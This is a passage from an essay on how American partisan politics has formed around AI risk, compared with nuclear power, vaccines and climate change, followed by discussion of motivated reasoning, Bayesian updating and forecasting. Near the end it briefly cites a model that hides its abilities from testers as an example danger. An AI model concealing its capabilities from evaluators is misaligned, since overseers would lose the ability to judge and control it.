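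Comparing the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines only approximates a natural experiment, because they differed in more than the route they took. The HPV vaccine was for girls approaching puberty, while doctors could give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, whose parents did not need to think about sex. The CDC recommended universal hepatitis B vaccination in 1991, when the parties were less hostile to each other than in 2006, when the HPV vaccine was introduced. Kahan and Landrum infer the importance of the route from the history, since no state tried the quiet route for HPV at the time. Britain and Australia offered the HPV vaccine through school programmes soon after it appeared, and most girls there took it. This fits Kahan and Landrum's explanation, though both countries have public health systems and politics unlike America's.

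Hepatitis B vaccination, once uncontroversial, has also become a partisan issue. In a survey of 1,637 adults in late 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025) found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans would probably recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. When asked for the youngest suitable age, 47% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans chose birth. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a CDC panel appointed by the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted 8–3 to stop recommending the birth dose for babies whose mothers test negative. A federal judge suspended the decision in March 2026.

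Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns was already falling before the vote. AONL's *Hepatitis B vaccines for infants fall 10% over two years* (2026) reports that it fell from 83.5% in 2023 to 73.2% in 2025, which the researchers connect with the distrust of vaccines that followed COVID-19. Republicans still distinguish between vaccines, however. In a March 2026 poll reported by Asianet Newsable, 69% of Trump voters considered the hepatitis B vaccine important, compared with 22% for the COVID-19 vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine's uncontroversial introduction seems to have protected it for about 30 years, until the dispute over the COVID-19 vaccine spread to it.

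### Climate change

Climate scientists warned of global warming, and at first politicians in both parties listened. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. But industry groups and conservative campaigners had long opposed environmental regulation, and in the 1990s many of them also disputed the science. After the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' emissions, people increasingly associated belief in warming with support for government control of industry.

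In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. In a 2022 Pew survey, which asked a different question, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country.

The evidence grew much stronger over the same period. The UN's climate panel described human influence on the climate as "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021. This did not bring the parties closer to agreement. Kahan and Landrum argue that once a belief marks loyalty to a group, people who reason well use their skill to defend it, so the most scientifically literate can be the most divided. Another possible explanation is that each party's supporters hear different accounts of the evidence from their own media. Either way,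 the climate dispute gives reason to doubt that clearer evidence of AI's dangers would settle the politics.

The division has also spread to the remedies. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Republicans now want the country to prioritise fossil fuels over wind and solar power, the reverse of their view in 2020. Gallup found that only 22% of Republicans want more emphasis on wind. Texas and Iowa, which are both usually Republican, are among the leading producers of wind power, so local economic benefit evidently does not guarantee that a technology will be popular with the party that runs the state.

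### Placing AI among the other cases

The table compares the cases. Its figures come from different questions, so small differences between them mean nothing.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | When American parties took sides | What it came to stand for | Partisan gap | Did evidence narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some of its own scientists and engineers, then environmentalists | 1970s | Reckless industry, and later clean electricity too | 17 points in 2025 | No clear sign; both parties became more favourable |
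| Modified food | Geneticists, then consumer and environmental groups | Never clearly | Unnatural food and corporate power, above all in Europe | About zero in 2016 | Experts and the public still disagreed in 2015 |
| Nanotechnology | A few technologists and campaigners | Never | Very little, to most people | None in 2006 | Balanced information slightly divided worldviews |
| HPV vaccine | Religious conservatives, about compulsion | 2006–07 | Teenage sex and parents' rights | Clearer by worldview than by party | Only when experts did not seem to take cultural sides |
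| Hepatitis B vaccine | Few people before the recent vaccine critics | Apparently after COVID-19 | Routine medicine, then distrust of health officials | 25 points in 2025 | No; the gap appeared after decades of use |
| Climate change | Scientists | 1990s | Government control of industry, or care for the planet | 55 points in 2022 | No; it widened |
| AI | Some of its own researchers and executives | 2025–26 | National strength, or the power of technology billionaires | 7 points in 2026 on general concern | Not so far |

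The partisan gap on AI is closer in size to the gap on nuclear power than to the one on climate change. Women have also been warier than men of both AI and nuclear power. In 2025, 74% of men and 44% of women told Pew that they favoured more nuclear plants, a wider gap than the one between the parties.

The speed of the change is less reassuring. The parties took about 11 years to move from near agreement on climate change to a gap of more than 30 points, while the gap on AI in the Pew series swung by 20 points in three years. The AI gap also changed direction, which did not clearly happen in any of the other disputes in the table. The closest parallel is Republicans' change of mind about energy priorities after 2020.

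AI has also lost the low profile that kept nanotechnology and, for a time, hepatitis B vaccination out of party politics. Most people have heard of it, the president has publicly associated himself with it, and rival donors spend heavily on campaigns about it. State bills such as Idaho's once let AI policy advance with little publicity, somewhat as the hepatitis B vaccine had. But while parents could ask their own doctor about the vaccine, hardly anyone has a trusted professional to ask about the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

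### What is different about AI

Americans eat genetically modified maize and wear sunscreen containing nanoparticles, mostly without thinking about either, but they know when they are using a chatbot and can judge for themselves whether it helps them. This could make AI harder to turn into a purely partisan symbol, because people who use it at work every day have information about it that no politician controls. So far, wider use does not seem to have made the public less worried. Using a chatbot also doesn't show people how a far more capable system would behave, just as using electricity doesn't show them whether the reactor that generates it is safe.

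AI developers who warn of catastrophe have precedents in the General Electric engineers, Berg and his fellow geneticists, and Bill Joy. But Berg and his colleagues suspended the experiments they feared, and the engineers gave up their jobs, while the heads of the leading AI companies are still building the technology they warn about. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, is more like the engineers.

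In Kahan's vaccine experiment, the division among participants disappeared when experts argued against the side their own values suggested. An executive who asks the government to restrain his own industry might similarly persuade individualists that his warning is not an attack on business, but the technology right has treated such requests as attempts to shut out competitors. An unexpected position may persuade people only if they can't see what the speaker gains from it.

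Nuclear power is the best guide to the fights over AI's buildings. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and the parties were 19 points apart. They were 15 points apart that summer on local data centres, though most Republicans opposed those too. The number of American reactors has fallen from 111 in 1990 to 94 now, and fear of accidents was one reason, along with high building costs. (Technology companies now want to reopen Three Mile Island to power data centres.)

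A town that keeps out a reactor protects itself from the worst effects of an accident. Keeping out a data centre spares residents the noise and the demand for electricity, but it doesn't protect them from an AI catastrophe, because a company can train the same system elsewhere and the effects would still reach the town. Residents could therefore win most local disputes without much changing the risk that worries AI safety advocates, unless refusals became so common that companies ran short of computing power.

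### Choosing the comparisons

A writer can make AI risk look exaggerated or obvious by choosing the right precedents. Sceptics can point to genetically modified food, since the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that it was less safe to eat than other food. People worried about AI can point to climate change, leaded petrol or asbestos, where the danger was real and industries disputed it for years. Neither list is evidence about AI, because the writer chose each case already knowing how it turned out.

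Whether the parties divided over an alarm also doesn't show whether it was justified. Climate scientists were right about warming, and the parties split. Chemists were also right when they warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, but the Reagan administration supported a treaty to control those gases, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Later studies have not supported fears that the HPV vaccine would make girls promiscuous, yet those fears divided Americans, while fears about eating genetically modified food have not.

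Some warnings are hard to classify as true or false alarms. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that a reactor accident could be terrible, but American regulators had tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody knows how many accidents those rules prevented. A warning that leads people to take precautions can look mistaken afterwards because the precautions worked. The historical record also contains only technologies that humanity survived, so even a complete list would be little help in estimating the chance of extinction. A fairer comparison would start with every technology that prompted a serious warning of catastrophe, and researchers would select them before checking what happened next.

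## Whether an identity-shaped belief can be rational

Since past technologies can't show who is right about AI, each camp tends to argue that its own way of reasoning is the sound one. AI safety advocates often appeal to expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would have reason to spend heavily on preventing it. Accelerationists appeal to history, in which new technology has repeatedly made people richer and healthier. They also consider it realistic to assume that China will build whatever America does not. Critics of both camps ask who gains money or power from these arguments.

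Many of the same people also explain away their opponents' views. Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult" and that its professionals are "paid to be doomers". In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On the other side, Yoshua Bengio has written that AI researchers, himself included, find it hard to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. AI ethics critics such as Burrell and Metcalf blame industry money.

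These explanations could all be at least partly true. Safety researchers earn a living by studying the danger, and Andreessen's firm has a lot of money in AI. But it is unclear how much these financial interests should count against what they say.

### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. Some of the first people to worry about superintelligence were transhumanists who had hoped to bring it about sooner, but that has no bearing on whether it would be dangerous. Similarly, Andreessen's investments don't make him wrong about the harm done by delaying cures.

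A belief's origin can still weaken the reason to trust it. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines learning that she believes Portland is the capital of Maine only because a hypnotist made her. Learning this would take away her reason for the belief, though it wouldn't show that the belief is false.

Some explanations of a belief also support it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also good evidence for it. "You only think AI is dangerous because you work at an AI company" could be an explanation of this kind if the employee has tested models that the public has never seen. It would cast more doubt on her belief if she had simply picked it up from colleagues.

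The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a harder case in his own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. Many people could say something similar about their religion or politics. Cohen's argument seems to show that keeping such beliefs is irrational, though Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, considers the argument fallacious.

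Something like this could happen in AI. Suppose a graduate has equally good offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and tosses a coin. If Jacob Coxon is right about the two companies, in a few years she will probably worry more about extinction if she joins Anthropic than if she joins OpenAI. Should knowing this make her less sure of whatever she ends up believing?

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, would say that it depends on how the job changed her mind. He compares such cases to a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement while leaving people feeling fine, so she should doubt her calculation even if it is correct. If the graduate has accepted weak arguments from colleagues that she would have rejected from strangers, she has broken her own standards of reasoning and should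 likewise become less confident.

But the job might have changed her standards, for instance by persuading her to put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In that case, Elga thinks the coin toss gives her no special reason for doubt. Her standards might be wrong, but so might anyone's, and the coin toss only makes this general worry more vivid. The superforecasters and worried specialists who debated AI risk in 2023 differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. On Elga's view, each side could learn that its community had taught it how to weigh such arguments and still reasonably keep its view.

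Vavova is less lenient. She holds that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it.

She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. A participant reads data on pet therapy for ill elderly people and decides that it works. The researchers then reveal that they showed half the participants subliminal images that made them misread the data. The participant can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have been in the other half. There is a 50% chance that she misread the data, and she must take that into account.

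In the same way, the graduate cannot assume that Anthropic's staff are right about extinction in order to argue that Anthropic is the better place to learn about AI risk. If she has no other reason to prefer one company's judgement, at least one of two equally good employers is misleading its staff, and it could be hers, so she should become less confident. She could keep her confidence if she had separate evidence that people at OpenAI defer more to their bosses. Vavova's test seems more useful than Elga's for disputes about AI, because people can compare communities by things other than their conclusions, such as the accuracy of their earlier forecasts.

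The strongest reply to all such arguments is that every belief depends partly on accidents of birth, language and schooling. Anyone who discounted every belief for that reason would have nothing left to reason with, even about how much to discount. White points out that if people needed independent grounds for trusting their reasoning before they relied on it, they would end up sceptical about everything. He thinks the worry about upbringing is really a worry about disagreement, since what troubles Cohen is that equally able people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion.

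Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, no one would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She accepts White's point about scepticism, though, so her principle requires a positive reason to think one is mistaken, not just the possibility of error. A Catholic who worries about AI does not have to give up that worry just because she might have felt differently in a secular family. She should ask whether, leaving AI aside, she has reason to think that Catholics are less reliable judges of new technology than other people, or that secular families who reach the opposite view are equally reliable.

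### Two people hear the same warning

People can also disagree without either of them reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose Ruth and Carl both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. They then hear the head of an AI laboratory warn of such a catastrophe on television.

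Ruth thinks executives seldom criticize their own product without cause. She puts the chance of such a warning at 60% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. Hearing one therefore triples her odds that the danger is real, from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

Carl suspects the executive of self-interest. If he thought the executive was equally likely to give the warning whether or not it was true, his ratio would be 1 and his estimate would stay at 10%. But he also suspects that someone who saw a real danger would probably stop building the technology, while someone with a disappointing product might exaggerate its power. He therefore puts the chance of a warning at 40% if the danger is real and 50% if it isn't. That makes his ratio 0.8 and his odds 0.8 to 9, so his estimate falls to about 8%.

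| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.8 |
| Estimate before the broadcast | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate after one warning | 25% | 8% |
| Estimate after three independent warnings | 75% | 5% |
| Estimate if the executive gives no warning | 5% | 12% |

They agreed before the broadcast and are now 17 points apart, though both updated correctly. Divergence alone does not prove bias. More evidence of the same kind would push them further apart, although Ruth should not multiply by 3 each time if later executives are only repeating the first.

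Identity can affect the ratio for good reasons. If Carl grew up in a town where executives promised jobs and then closed the factory, he has some evidence about how far to trust executives. But the ratio can be inaccurate even when the arithmetic is correct, because Ruth or Carl may be badly wrong about how often laboratory heads give warnings without cause.

The example also shows where bias could enter. Carl might have chosen 0.8 only after hearing the warning, because he disliked what it implied about regulation, and his arithmetic would look the same. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan proposes a kind of experiment meant to distinguish such bias from honest updating, but telling them apart has turned out to be difficult.

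### Tests of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a certain conclusion, not only to be accurate. Identity-protective cognition is the kind that keeps people loyal to a group. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* connects psychologists' research on identity-protective cognition with the philosophers' problem of upbringing. If the research is right, it could give people the independent reason for self-doubt that Vavova asks for.

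The best-known experiment is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed each person the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

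| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that controlled guns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cities with gun control did better, as the percentages in the last column show, but participants had to work out those percentages themselves. At a glance, gun control seems to fail because crime rose in most of the cities that had it, and in more of those cities (223) than in the other group (107). Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

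The problem stumped 59% of participants. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly about skin cream but only 57% did about guns. Politics did not meaningfully affect the answers about skin cream. On guns, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points.

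Kahan and colleagues concluded that people good with numbers accept the obvious answer when it suits them, but check the figures and find the mistake when it doesn't. If so, better education would not end disputes over risk and might make them worse. But the 20-point difference between the more and less numerate had a margin of error of 16 points, so even the original evidence was fairly weak.

Most attempts to replicate the result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans who read data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

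Kahan had argued that some replications failed because their samples did not represent typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a high-quality national sample of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. They kept the numbers from the original study and tested five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether the answer was welcome or not. On guns, the bias was larger among the less numerate, the opposite of the original finding, though the difference could be due to chance.

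Identity therefore seems to affect how people read data, but there is little reason to think it affects clever people more. Even the 9.3 points may not all be motivated reasoning. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the usual experiments change more than one thing at a time. When researchers switch a study's conclusion from welcome to unwelcome, they usually also make it less plausible to the reader, which is a fair reason for extra scrutiny. When they switch the party that endorses a message, they also change what the reader can infer from the endorsement, as with Ruth and Carl. Stagnaro's team tried to address the first problem by asking people what they already believed. Allowing for those beliefs only reduced the effect of identity from 9.3 points to 8.1, which suggests that identity has some effect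 of its own, although a short survey measures earlier beliefs only roughly.

In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a related criticism of research on climate change. People who sincerely want to be accurate may still disagree about which sources are credible. A Republican who trusts industry scientists and a Democrat who trusts the UN's climate panel could read the same report and end up disagreeing more, and an observer could not tell from their answers whether either was protecting an identity. The same criticism applies to Kahan's experiments on whom people accept as an expert.

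Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to avoid some of these problems. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so the order of the evidence should not matter (3 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 3). If people learn the same facts in a different order and reach different conclusions, something other than Bayes' rule must be affecting their beliefs. For example, a person who already knows which side they are supposed to be on might read later evidence less fairly.

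Their first experiment used real American ballot measures with supporters in both parties. Participants read reasons for or against a measure and learned which party's figures had endorsed it, in random order. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in the measure's favour, but it had no more influence when it came first. The endorsement did not detectably change how people read the reasons. They seem to have treated it as information, much as they would a friend's recommendation.

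In the second experiment, which made no mention of parties, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a measure. Among those who learned their side only after reading the evidence, participants arguing for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari suggest, cautiously, that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If they are right, people who debate AI risk for a living have more reason to doubt their own fairness than voters who hear about the debate on the news. The first experiment doesn't rule out partisan bias about AI, though, because ballot measures may arouse less loyalty than a technology the president favours.

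### When it pays to conform

Kahan and colleagues also argue that accepting the group's view can be sensible for an individual. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, because a single vote or purchase changes almost nothing. But someone who holds an opinion the group rejects can lose friends or even a job.

If everyone does this, society takes longer to agree on the facts, leaving everyone exposed to dangers it could have dealt with. No individual can fix the problem by dissenting, since that would harm them socially without changing the policy. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more cow, but together they ruin the pasture. The failed replications do not count against this argument, because it concerns people's incentives and does not depend on numerate people being more biased.

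"Rational" has a different meaning here from the one it had for Ruth and Carl. Kahan's argument shows that a belief can be useful to the person who holds it, but not that the evidence supports it. If someone's opinion about whether AI is dangerous helps them socially, that gives them no reason to think the opinion is correct.

The argument probably applies to only a few people's beliefs about AI so far. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts become symbols of loyalty; Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. Most voters care little about AI compared with other issues, and a Republican who fears AI is unlikely to lose friends over it. A safety researcher who decides that the risk is negligible could lose much more, as could the founder of an AI company who tells investors that the risk is 20%.

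The argument assumes that a person's mistaken beliefs are harmless, which is false for the most powerful people in the dispute. What a senator or the head of a leading laboratory believes about extinction can affect how fast companies build AI. These people may also be under the greatest pressure to agree with their allies, and they spend much of their time arguing for a side.

### Checks anyone can apply

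One simple check is to imagine the same words coming from someone in the other party. A Democrat who agrees with Bernie Sanders that AI companies are reckless could imagine hearing this from Steve Bannon, who has said much the same. Reacting differently doesn't prove bias because, as Tappin and colleagues point out, the speaker's identity can carry information. But the listener should be able to say what that information is, such as a record of false predictions or a financial interest. Carl discounts executives' warnings as self-interested, so he should also discount their promises that AI is safe, which help sell the product too.

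People who have to take a side can also benefit from reading the evidence before choosing one, because knowing the side in advance enlarged the effect in Little and Nunnari's experiment. Putting figures into their simplest form can help too. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's ideological bias in reading numbers dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. Converting the 223 and 107 cities into 75% and 84% takes a minute with a calculator and makes the wrong answer much harder to defend.

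A more demanding check is to say in advance what would change your mind, and in which direction. If a warning would make Ruth more worried, its absence has to make her less worried. By their own numbers, if the executive said nothing about danger, Ruth would fall from 10% to about 5% and Carl would rise from 10% to about 12%. If Carl finds that absurd, he doesn't believe his ratio of 0.8, and should probably use 1 and stay at 10%. Someone who treats warnings as proof of danger and silence as proof of a cover-up is counting both outcomes as evidence for the same side, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

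Sometimes nothing in the near future would change a person's mind by much, as the participants in the 2023 debate found when they looked for questions that would bring them closer. Finding this out early can at least prevent another eight-week argument.

People can also write down forecasts with probabilities and dates, and score them later. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. One forecast shows very little, since unlikely things do happen, but a few dozen begin to show whose judgement is reliable.

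Such a score can test some of the beliefs behind a person's estimate of the chance of extinction, though it can't settle the estimate itself. Ruth and Carl disagree about whether laboratory heads give warnings without good cause. They could list the next 20 specific dangers that laboratory heads describe, such as a model that can hide its abilities from testers, and each forecast how many will be confirmed by outside evaluators within a year. If evaluators confirmed 15, Carl would have good reason to take the next warning more seriously, and if they confirmed two, Ruth should lower her ratio.
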